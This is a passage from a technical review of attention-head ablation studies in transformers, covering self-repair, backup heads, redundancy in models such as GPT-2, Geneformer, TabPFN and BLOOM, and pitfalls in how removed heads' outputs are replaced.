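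One cause is layer normalisation, the final rescaling before the model calculates its logits. It divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that measures the stream's size. A head that strongly promotes the right word tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. Dividing by the smaller number $S'$ then amplifies everything that remains. If no later component responds, the change is

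$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Bigl(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Bigr)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The model recovers 0.19 of the 0.5 it lost, even though no other head or neuron has changed its behaviour.

This kind of repair depends partly on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda tested three replacements for one head in Pythia-160M. Normalisation amplified the remaining logits on 91 per cent of the selected tokens when they used the head's output on other text, on 99 per cent when they used its average output, and on every token when they used zeros. For another head, using zeros could raise the score of the correct word.

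Across many layers, normalisation restored about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough, partly because they capped each token's percentage at 0 and 100. Elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If the network restored 60 per cent of a head's direct effect in total, and normalisation contributed 30 of those percentage points, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

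Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the MLP layers. Many of these had been lowering the score of the correct word, and lowered it less once the head was removed. The neurons responsible varied from token to token. After the removal of one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that many heads can do the same task, and that each does it only if no earlier head has. In support of this, they found that the backup name movers start to copy names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. The backup heads also copy names in some other kinds of text, so they do more than back up the name movers on this task.

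### Backup or weaker opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing takes over when a component is removed. Instead, the removal reveals opposition that was already present. They tested this by weakening a component's signal gradually. Their scale $\lambda$ runs from 1, the normal signal, through 0, which carries no information about which of two answers is right, to −1, the signal for the opposite answer. They modelled the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer as a straight line:

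$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models as they judged whether statements were true. For 68 of 81 directions in the models' internal space, many of them the outputs of single neurons, the contribution followed a reliably sloping line as the signal's strength changed. In 52 cases the slope was negative, so the contribution grew as the signal weakened. If a component switched on only when needed, its contribution would instead stay constant until the signal became weak enough, then increase. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

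In the true-or-false task, normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, but the two studies measured different quantities on different tasks.

The straight lines are good evidence that compensation is gradual, but they do not show that the components opposed the right answer beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative slope a counterweight. In a later study of GPT-2 small, the eight backup name movers had a combined contribution of 0.57 before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards. This gives a slope of −1.11, although the combined contribution supported the right answer both times, so at least in this case compensation involves more than a release of opposition.

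### Finding backups by removing heads together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding backup heads without testing every combination. Removing the three name movers reduced GPT-2 small's lead for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29 on the study's prompts. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

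The method starts from a set $S$ of heads already known to matter. It measures the effect of removing each other head $u$ twice, once with $S$ in place and once with $S$ gone, and ranks the heads by the increase:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z_M$ is the logits after removing the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the average size of a change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. In the OR gate, removing B has no effect while A is present but a large effect once A is gone, so B scores high. The idle head C scores zero. GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads besides the name movers, and scoring them all takes 284 runs over the test sentences.

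Gong and colleagues checked whether the ranking recovered the eight backup name movers. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head with a probability of 0.941. The same probability was 0.665 for the best score based only on the intact model, and 0.758 for ranking heads by their effect after removal of the name movers, without subtracting their earlier effect. The method's average precision, which rewards placing the backups near the top, was 0.557, so the top of its ranking still contains false positives.

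This success comes partly from the fact that Wang and colleagues selected the backups for their direct influence after the name movers were removed. Ranking heads simply by the change in their direct contribution does even better, at 0.971, but it requires knowing which two names to compare, which conditional co-ablation does not.

A matched control suggests that comparable damage elsewhere would not activate the same heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the model's output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the probability fell from 0.941 to about 0.40, no better than chance. Normalisation does not explain the result either, because holding the normalisation factors at their original values while removing the name movers raised the probability to 0.983.

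They also tested whether the backups compensate for the loss of the name movers. After removing the name movers, they held the eight backups at their original outputs so that they could not respond to the removal. The lead fell by a further 0.57. Holding the method's own top eight heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random results varied widely.

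The evidence beyond this task is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared each head's score with the repair it actually performed in twelve further tests. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of them, but the average was only 0.12. In eight other models, they added high-scoring heads to incomplete circuits for repeating earlier text. This worked better than adding random heads in all eight, but in three, adding the next most obvious induction heads worked at least as well.

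### A wider community of induction heads

Rushing and Nanda had the impression that other heads do not compensate for missing induction heads, the heads that continue repeated passages. But in the earlier results from *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removing the five clearest induction heads did much less damage than removing the larger group around them, which suggests that other heads do compensate. The difference is greatest in the larger GPT-2 models.

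The study finds these groups from the model's weights alone. A head writes into some directions of the residual stream and reads from others. For a head that writes through a matrix $W$ and a later one that reads through a matrix $R$, the coupling is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

The link between two attention heads is strong when the second head reads from the directions the first writes into. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible links were much stronger than usual for their type and distance. An algorithm that finds densely linked groups then sorted most of the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contains all five induction heads and two of the three name movers.

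To test this community, the study used sequences of 128 random tokens followed by a copy of the same tokens. An intact model predicts the copy far better than the original, and the table shows how much of this advantage the model lost when the study replaced heads' outputs with averages. The controls are random sets of the same number of heads from outside the community.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads removed | Whole community removed | Random heads removed |
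|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |

The clearest result is from GPT-2 medium. Removing the community raised the model's loss on the copied tokens from 0.20 to 11.70, almost the same as its loss on the first, random half, which hardly changed. Removing only the five induction heads raised the loss on the copy to just 0.62. In GPT-2 large, removing a quarter of all heads also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, and even removing the random sets did considerable damage. Some of the increase in loss in that model therefore comes from general damage.

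In GPT-2 small, the study also found redundancy involving a single head, 4.11, which attends to the previous word. Induction heads rely on such information to recognise a repeated passage. Removing head 4.11 destroyed only 1.9 per cent of the advantage. Removing the 24 other community heads, excluding the five induction heads, destroyed 13.5 per cent. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9 per cent. Head 4.11 and the other 24 can therefore largely compensate for each other, which neither separate removal would reveal.

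These results show that other heads in the community contribute to copying besides the five obvious ones, but not whether those other heads change their behaviour after a removal or were already doing the same work. The study also compared this community only with random sets, not with the model's other communities, so it is less clear how well the weights alone separate different functions.

### What a small effect can mean

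If removing a head changes little, the head may be unused, it may have a duplicate that was already active, or another head may take over only once it is removed. Removing single heads, as Michel and colleagues did in the translation network, cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

Measuring a head's direct effect can show that the head is active, as it did for the name movers. It is less useful for heads such as 4.11, which act through other heads. Removing these heads together gives better evidence, as long as the same number of other heads is removed together as a control.

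To tell whether suspected backup heads are duplicates or replacements, an experimenter can remove the original head while holding the backups at their original outputs. Performance should hold up if the backups were already supplying the necessary output, but fall if they have to change their outputs to compensate. It fell when Gong and colleagues held the backup name movers fixed.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding important heads than it might seem, because it is usually partial. A few heads matter so much more than the rest that they tend to stand out even if removal reveals only part of their effect. The argument is reasonable for ordinary text but weaker for narrow tasks such as the one with the names, where the model recovers almost completely. Heads of middling importance can also be misclassified when a threshold determines which heads count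 as important.

A more fundamental objection is that the repair may be an artefact of removal. Removing a head can put a network into a state that no input would cause, and networks in normal use never have a head missing. Rushing and Nanda originally assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but the role of normalisation led them to suspect that some of the repair is a side effect. The matched controls on the name task show that the response there is specific to the heads removed, but it could still be a side effect.

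Repair also occurs when heads are damaged instead of removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* describes an experiment in which the weights of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads were stored as 4-bit numbers, a common way to save memory. The rest of the network again made up for part of the damage. The researchers deliberately calibrated the compression badly, so the damage was probably greater than in normal use.

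## Models of cells and tables: when removing the chosen heads changes nothing

Removing a promising head may change little for reasons other than self-repair. The head may play no part in the task, or the measure may be unable to detect its removal. A 2026 evaluation of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, leaves several such explanations open.

### Heads that match known gene regulation

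Geneformer receives a list of the genes in a cell, ordered from most to least active, and learns to fill in genes missing from the list. Some genes regulate others, switching them on or off. According to its documentation, training encoded the hierarchy of this regulatory network in the model's attention weights. If so, heads that link regulating genes to their targets should matter for the model's predictions.

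Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this on a version of Geneformer with 324 heads, 18 in each of 18 layers. He first ranked the heads by how well their attention identified the gene pairs in TRRUST, a database of known regulatory relationships. Individual heads had AUCs between 0.34 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

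The second step used experiments in which biologists had silenced one gene at a time in a human cell line and recorded which other genes changed in activity. For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov used the attention weight between that gene and every other gene to predict whether the other gene would change. With all heads in place, the average AUC was 0.704.

Kendiukhov then compared 13 conditions, most of which zeroed a set of heads without further training. The table shows the AUC by the number of heads affected. The last row comes from a separate test with uniform attention.

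| Heads affected | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match to TRRUST, removed | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.701 |
| Worst match to TRRUST, removed | 0.706 | 0.707 | – | – |
| Random, removed | – | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.703 |
| Best match to TRRUST, uniform attention | 0.704 | 0.703 | – | – |

Removing all 18 heads of layer 14 left the AUC unchanged at 0.704. So did zeroing the MLP (feed-forward) block in layer 15, or the blocks in layers 13 to 15 together. Kendiukhov concludes that the predictive signal is redundant and distributed across the network, and that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

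The result from a single set of 20 random heads cannot show that regulatory heads matter less than random ones in general. Removing those 20 heads lowered the AUC significantly, but removing 50 random heads did not, and at 50 heads, removing the regulatory set did slightly more damage than removing the random one. In an earlier round with three random sets, only one had a significant effect.

### Where the score comes from

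Some of the scores may have stayed the same because of where they were measured, not because of redundancy. The AUC of 0.704 with all heads in place matches the one Kendiukhov reports for the attention weights of layer 13, the main layer in the study. This suggests that the scores after removal also come from layer 13. If they do, removing the heads of layer 14 could not have changed them, because layer 14 runs later. Zeroing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 could not have changed them either, because those MLPs all run after the attention in layer 13. The paper lists a change of 0.0000 in all of these cases.

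The same problem may affect many of the regulatory heads. Attention matches TRRUST best in the late layers, with a peak in layer 15, so some of the chosen heads probably also come too late to influence the score. By contrast, zeroing the MLP layer in layer 8, well before layer 13, changed the AUC by 0.005. (The text calls this a drop, but the paper's list of tests gives it the sign of a gain.)

Kendiukhov checked that the interventions had an effect inside the model. In an essay about the project, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, Kendiukhov explains that this check is necessary because removing a head whose output was already close to zero doesn't show whether the model relies on it. Intervening on the regulatory heads changed Geneformer's final output 23 times as much as intervening on the same number of random heads.

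However, the AUC depends on attention weights inside the network, not on the final output. Removing heads after layer 13 could change the output a great deal without changing the AUC, which is the pattern Kendiukhov found. It would be more useful to check whether the attention weights behind the score had changed.

### Rival explanations and their controls

Kendiukhov suggests that the important computation happens in the value vectors and MLP layers, so this prediction does not use attention patterns. The experiment cannot test this, because the score consists of attention weights, not Geneformer's predictions. A direct test would delete a gene from the input, record how the model's predictions for other genes change, and repeat this without the regulatory heads. Kendiukhov also scored each pair of genes by how similar the heads' outputs were for the two genes, since these outputs include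 the value vectors. The best layer reached an AUC of 0.587, compared with 0.787 for attention weights in the same test. This does not support the idea that the value vectors hold the missing information, but comparing outputs is a crude way to look for it, because each output blends information from many genes.

The measure may also be insensitive. Removing 20 random heads caused the largest loss, which was only about 3.5 per cent of the AUC's advantage over guessing. Some interventions did change the score significantly, but it is unclear how far it would fall if Geneformer lost all its information about regulation. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study lacks a decisive positive control, a case in which the method recovers regulation known to be there. For head removal, one check would be to remove every head before layer 13. If the AUC stayed near 0.7, those heads could not be producing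 it.

The best-supported alternative explanation is that the prediction needs only simple facts about each gene. Genes whose activity varies widely are likely to change no matter which gene the experimenter silences. Ranking genes by this variance, without any model, gives an AUC of 0.881. Combining variance with average activity and the share of cells in which a gene goes undetected gives 0.895, and adding Geneformer's attention lowers this by 0.0004. In a second cell type, the simple features reached 0.942, and attention again added almost nothing.

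Attention that merely favours variable or highly active genes would therefore score well above 0.5 even if it encoded nothing about regulation. Geneformer's input already ranks genes by activity, so many heads could supply this information. Removing any few of them would then make little difference, but the remaining information would not be about regulation.

To control for this, Kendiukhov compared each gene that changed with five unchanged genes that had similar simple features. The AUC of attention fell to 0.609, losing almost half of its advantage over guessing. The study's 37 analyses do not include repeating the head removals on these matched genes, which would show whether the regulatory heads contribute to the remaining advantage.

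It is also possible that Geneformer never learned much about regulation, in which case its heads would have no regulatory function to perform. Kendiukhov leaves this open, but cites an independent comparison in which none of five models of this kind predicted the effects of silencing genes better than simple linear methods.

Redundancy remains a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require removing larger sets of heads, and combinations of heads suspected of doing the same work. The largest set removed contained only 15 per cent of the heads. A follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), extends removal from pairs to groups of three and reports massive redundancy among features. Features are learned patterns of activation that can involve many heads, so this result does not establish that the heads are redundant.

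Other models of biological data gave a different result. *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* examines two models of DNA sequences and scGPT, another model of gene activity. Heads whose attention matched biological features mattered more for the models' tasks than uninformative heads in the same layers, so depth cannot explain the difference. Matching heads to known biology can therefore identify useful ones, at least when usefulness is measured by task performance.

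### Equally focused heads in TabPFN

The Geneformer study chose heads by what they attend to. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that how sharply a head focuses its attention is no better a guide to which heads matter. TabPFN-2.5 receives a table of examples with known answers, plus a new row, and predicts the answer for that row without further training. The version studied has 18 layers, each with three heads that connect the columns of a row.

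They used two artificial tasks. In the first, the answer is $y = a \cdot b + c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are random numbers. In the second, it is the square of the sum of 50 random numbers. To measure focus, they calculated the entropy of each head's attention and divided it by its largest possible value:

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\ln F}\sum_{k=1}^{F} \alpha_k \ln \alpha_k$$

Here $F$ is the number of positions a head can attend to, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight it gives to position $k$. The result is 0 if all the attention goes to one position and 1 if it is spread evenly across positions. The first task has four positions, one each for $a$, $b$, $c$ and the answer.

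In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 both had an entropy of 0.22. A head would have this entropy if it gave about 94 per cent of its attention to one position and divided the rest equally among the others. Removing head 2 changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, but removing head 0 had almost no effect. As with the prompt-reading heads in the image generator, the attention pattern alone was not enough to tell whether a head mattered.

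When Gupta and colleagues cancelled the combined output of all three heads at the answer's position in layer 5, the prediction fell from 4.12 to −0.32. This result shows that the measure could detect a large loss, and so provides the kind of positive control that the Geneformer study lacked.

They also ran the reverse test, in which they shifted some of the input numbers, inserted a single head's output from the original run, and measured how far the prediction moved back. On the first task, restoring head 2 helped most in layer 6, whereas removing it did most damage in layer 0. The three heads looked about equally important when restored, with largest effects of 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations, but head 2 appeared about five times as important as the others when heads were removed.

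These results are compatible. Head 2 in layer 0 may act like one input of an AND gate, because the prediction needs it but restoring it alone cannot repair a corrupted run. Head 2 in layer 6 may act more like one input of an OR gate. Restoring it can bring back part of the prediction, but it has substitutes. The two tests also cover different information, since removal takes away everything the head contributes and restoration brings back only what the shifted numbers had changed.

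On the second task, removing head 2 had the largest effect in layer 16, where it changed the prediction by 0.074 standard deviations. Removing it in layer 0 still changed the prediction by 0.066, almost as much as on the first task. The main difference is that layer 16 had become important too, although Gupta and colleagues describe the change as a shift from layer 0. They tentatively attribute it to the task's complexity, but two artificial tasks are too few to tell what caused it.

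Gupta and colleagues also restored the entire residual stream after each layer in turn. The prediction recovered almost completely every time, which they consider consistent with a highly distributed representation. But restoring the whole stream gives later layers the same input as in the original run, so the prediction would recover whether one head or fifty produced the relevant information.

### Collapsed heads in BLOOM

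In many language models, some heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever the text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing such heads from Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 had a negligible effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The paper concludes that these heads are redundant and recommends pruning them. However, it defines them partly by the fact that removing them has almost no effect, so the finding is partly circular.

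Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, argues that such heads have failed during training and could still become useful. In four BLOOM language models, 31 to 44 per cent of heads attended mostly to the first token. They were concentrated in the upper half of each layer's numbering, which Schallon traces to ALiBi, the method BLOOM uses to take account of word positions. ALiBi lowers a head's attention scores in proportion to distance:

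$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m_h\,(i-j), \qquad m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

Here $i$ is the position of the current token, $j$ is the position of an earlier one, and $H$ is the number of heads in a layer. The slope $m_h$ depends on the head's number $h$, counted from zero.

Schallon attributes the collapse to the steepest slopes, but the paper's table shows that the collapsed heads have the gentlest ones. In a layer with 16 heads, a distance of 100 tokens lowers the score by 70.7 for head 0 and only 0.39 for head 15. The first token is also the most distant, so it always receives the largest penalty. A simpler explanation is that only heads with gentle slopes can attend to the first token in a long text. ALiBi may therefore determine which heads can collapse without causing the collapse. Models that encode position differently also have collapsed heads.

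Schallon repaired collapsed heads in BLOOM-1b7 by giving them new random query, key and value matrices and setting their output projections to zero, so that they would not disrupt the model at first. Schallon then trained only these heads. After two rounds, the number of "healthy" heads had risen from 242 to 379, out of 384. Training the collapsed heads without randomising them first repaired none in 15 epochs.

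"Healthy" mainly means that a head gives no more than half its attention to the first token. An untrained head with random matrices would probably meet that standard, so the number of healthy heads does not show that the repaired heads do anything useful. The model's perplexity improved from 16.99 to 15.10 on its training text but worsened from 21.45 to 28.76 on 12 other prompts. A version trained on C4, a collection of web pages, improved from 32.42 to 29.30 on unseen C4 pages but also got worse on the 12 prompts.

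The improvement on C4 is better evidence that the repaired heads contribute, but extra training on similar text could also explain it. When Schallon gave the same treatment to 18 further heads, 14 of which were already healthy, perplexity on the training text briefly fell to 12.70. The gains therefore do not depend on the heads having collapsed. A fairer comparison would retrain an equal number of healthy heads and no collapsed ones. Removing the same heads before and after the repair would also help, because removal should do more damage afterwards if the heads had become useful.

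A head can be both "dormant" and redundant, though Schallon contrasts the two. A network can do without a head that never learned anything, just as it can do without a duplicate. If the repair works as Schallon believes, a failed head could be safe to remove and still worth retraining.

Attention to the first token may also be useful. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes how a head can put its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, and so add almost nothing to the residual stream. In the paper's experiments, a single-layer attention head learned to do this when its task required it to suppress its output under certain conditions. A head that appears idle on one text may therefore be active on another, and testing it on a narrow set of inputs could make it look redundant.

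A head that focuses strongly on the first token may still affect performance. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports removing individual heads from models that process both sound and video. Among heads that gave similar amounts of attention to such tokens, removing some improved performance and removing others reduced it.

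## An audit of head removal in GPT-2 small

In the Geneformer study, many of the removals may have come too late in the network to affect the score. Huang found a different mistake in an existing program for removing heads from GPT-2 small. The program was not removing single heads. Huang corrected it, then examined the experiment's measure of performance and its comparison with other heads.

The main task was copying. Each prompt listed four common English words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. After "river lamp stone glass. river lamp stone", the right answer is "glass". Induction heads make this kind of copying possible. For comparison, Huang asked the model to add two numbers from 1 to 20. Each task had 200 prompts.

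### Zeroing a slice after the heads are mixed

Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small returns 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a vector of 768 numbers, and the output projection turns this into another vector of the same length. A program can cut either vector into 12 slices of 64, but each slice belongs to a single head only before the projection. Afterwards, every number can contain contributions from all 12 heads. The program that Huang audited zeroed slices after the projection.

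Two heads that return one number each are enough to show the difference. Suppose that head A returns 2 and head B returns 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{(2,\ 4)}_{\text{from A}} + \underbrace{(3,\ 1)}_{\text{from B}} = (5,\ 5)$$

To remove A, the experimenter must replace the 2 with 0 before the multiplication, which leaves B's contribution of (3, 1). If the experimenter instead zeroes the first number of the result, (0, 5) remains. This deletes more from B (3) than from A (2), and keeps the 4 that A added to the second number.

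Huang measured the effect of removing each of the 144 heads with both methods, using half of the copying prompts. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the methods had none of their five most important heads in common. The lack of overlap is little further evidence that the methods disagree, because two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would share no top-five heads about 84 per cent of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001.

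The mistake is easy to miss because the wrong method still changes the model's predictions and produces a ranking. Huang's tests check that the corrected program zeroes only the requested head's slice, and that the original output returns when the intervention is switched off. Pinier and colleagues also zeroed slices before the projection. They note that all their rankings must give the same result once every head is gone. This provides a check on the program, but it would not reveal the mistake Huang found, since zeroing every slice removes all the heads whether it is done before or after the projection.

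### Accuracy at the floor and near the ceiling

GPT-2 small copied the right word 99.5 per cent of the time and got none of the sums right. Accuracy on the sums could not fall any further, so it could not show whether removing a head did any harm. Accuracy on copying could fall, but only if another word became more probable than the right one. For example, if removing a head lowered the right word's probability from 0.6 to 0.3 and raised its closest rival's from 0.1 to 0.2, the right word would be half as probable but accuracy would stay the same.

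Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer in nats (natural-log units). A drop of 0.69 nats halves a probability. The average was −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for the sums, which correspond to probabilities of about 44 per cent and 0.06 per cent. Log-probabilities hardly change when a model is almost certain, as in the Minecraft agent, but at 44 per cent they can rise or fall substantially.

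Changes in log-probability are harder to interpret for the sums. GPT-2 small cannot do these sums, so a fall in the log-probability of the right answer may only mean that the model assigns less probability to numbers in general. It does not show that the model has lost an ability to add.

### Choosing heads on one half of the data and testing them on the other

Huang chose five heads using 100 copying prompts and measured their effects on the other 100, because choosing and testing heads on the same data inflates the measured effects. The full rankings of heads on the two sets of prompts had a correlation of 0.974, so chance had little influence on the choice in this case.

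The table gives the average loss in nats on the second half. The ranges contain the middle 90 per cent of losses for 1,000 random sets of five heads.

| Heads removed | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

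A loss of 0.412 nats makes the right word about a third less probable. None of the random sets had an effect as large as that of the selected heads. If $k$ out of $B$ random sets do at least as well, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

With $k = 0$ and $B = 1{,}000$, this is 0.001, the smallest value the test can give.

Matching the layers matters because four of the five heads selected in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where removing a head can affect every later layer. Most heads chosen at random from the whole model come from later layers. Removing the selected heads also did far more damage than removing others from the same layers, so depth alone does not explain the effect.

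However, Huang removed heads only one at a time. The 0.412 figure is the average of five separate removals, and the figures for the random sets are averages of the same kind. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when all five heads are missing, whether they duplicate one another, or how much other heads compensate for each removed head.

The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model with 20 random sets, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The researchers increased the number to 250 for two of the comparisons. They also used two kinds of control, one matched only by layer and the other also matched by how much attention the heads gave to the image. One selected set did more damage than all 20 of the attention-matched sets but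 not all 20 of the layer-matched ones, so whether a set passes the test can depend on the choice of control.

*ObserverBench* (2026) describes a design that separates the steps further. The researchers ranked 784 heads by their attention to the relevant information, removed the top 32 one at a time on one set of prompts, and kept eight. They tested these eight on 256 new prompts against control heads from the same layers. They chose controls with similar attention and output size, without looking at how the controls affected the task. This avoids the weakness of studies whose control heads are already known to have little effect. Removing the selected heads lowered the model's preference for the right answer much more than removing the controls did.

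### Are the heads specific to copying?

A head that matters for copying may matter for everything else too. To test this, Huang subtracted the five heads' average effect on the sums from their average effect on copying. Removing a selected head had an average effect of 0.273 nats on the sums, about two thirds of its effect on copying, which left a difference of 0.139 nats. Nearly 8 per cent of the random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078).

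Huang had committed in advance to repeating the experiment only once, with 500 prompts per task. Removing the selected heads again affected copying much more than removing either kind of random set, but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 nats, and no random set matched it. There is therefore good evidence in DistilGPT2, but not in GPT-2 small, that removing the selected heads affects copying more than sums.

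The positions of the selected heads in GPT-2 small also suggest a more general role. Three of the five are in the first layer, so they cannot be induction heads, which rely on an earlier attention layer. They may prepare information that the model uses for many kinds of text. Comparing copying with another task that GPT-2 small can do would test this better than the sums did.

The same difficulty appears in larger models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the components most important to each of six tasks in five language models. They used 1,000 examples to find each task's components and 200 others to test them. For most tasks, removing these components did more damage than removing random sets of the same size and composition. But with one method of finding components, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than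 removing the sets found for other tasks. With another method, the gap was 5.4 points.

Random controls can therefore show that a set of components is important without showing that it is specific to a task. These sets contained whole MLP layers as well as attention heads, and many of the shared components were MLP layers, so the small gaps are weaker evidence about heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, though, the few heads that several tasks shared had general roles.

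### How much of the damage comes from the zeros

Huang replaced the heads' outputs only with zeros, and acknowledges that the zeros themselves may cause part of the damage. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. Setting that head's output to zero could do great damage, even though replacing it with its average would change nothing.

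Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information the model uses, and spoofing supplies misleading information. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, and one component's output indicates which is right. Without that information, the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output for the other answer, the model will give the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. Setting the output to zero can mislead the model in a similar way if later layers treat the zero as a signal, or if it conflicts with the outputs of other components.

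Li and Janson measured the size of this problem in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They removed each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers separately, using different methods to choose the replacement value. The second column of the table shows the average change in the model's predictions. The third shows, for the median component, the damage under the best constant replacement as a percentage of the damage under each method. The last column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a more targeted replacement, which uses the component's output on the same sentence with different names.

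| Replacement | Average damage | Damage under best constant, as a share (%) | Rank correlation with targeted replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Average output | 0.0405 | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Output on a random input | 0.0559 | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 100 | 0.907 |
| Output on the same sentence with other names | 0.0296 | 88.9 | 1 |

For the median component, a better constant would have avoided about 89 per cent of the damage from zero ablation. The choice of replacement also changes which components look important. The ranking from zero ablation agrees with the targeted ranking much less than the other rankings do. The targeted ranking is an imperfect standard, because its replacement values still contain some information about the sentence, but Li and Janson consider targeted replacement the best of the earlier methods when suitable sentence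 pairs exist.

GPT-2 may be especially sensitive to replacement with zeros. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean replacement for individual units, which are smaller than heads, in seven families of language models. The effects of the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five families, including Llama and Mistral, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. In those five families, the average activations were almost zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same. This fits the earlier finding that removing five mathematics heads from Llama-3.1-8B had similar effects with zeros and averages. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero, so repeating Huang's experiment with averages could change the results considerably.

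Some methods are less sensitive to what replaces a removed head's output. Gong and colleagues recomputed their ranking of backup heads in GPT-2 small using zeros, averages, outputs from other inputs and random noise as replacements, and found that the ranking remained stable.

Replacing activations with zeros can mislead, as an experiment on vision transformers shows. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied register tokens, which are extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. When they replaced the registers' activations with zeros in the network DINOv3, its accuracy in classifying images fell from 62.0 to 25.4 per cent. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent when they used averages instead, and 62.0 per cent when they used random noise or the registers from other images.

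The network needed plausible activations in these positions, but they did not have to be specific to the image. Parodi and colleagues also found that replacing the token that summarises the whole image with averages destroyed performance, so the test could detect a loss of necessary information. They removed tokens rather than heads, but a head's output can also include a part that is largely the same for every input.

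The replacement value matters even more when an experimenter keeps a few components and removes the rest. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that removing the components identified as important for a prediction gave results within seven percentage points of one another under zero, mean and resample ablation. When only those components were kept, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases under zero ablation but only 3 per cent under resample ablation. Zero ablation also removes components that oppose the prediction, which can raise the right answer's score above its level in the intact model. A prediction that survives this test under zero ablation may therefore do so partly because the opposing components are gone.

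### A ladder of claims

Huang arranges claims about a head by strength. The descriptions of the evidence in this table use copying as the example.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The head's activity varies with copying |
| Decodability | A simple classifier can predict the repeated word from the head's output |
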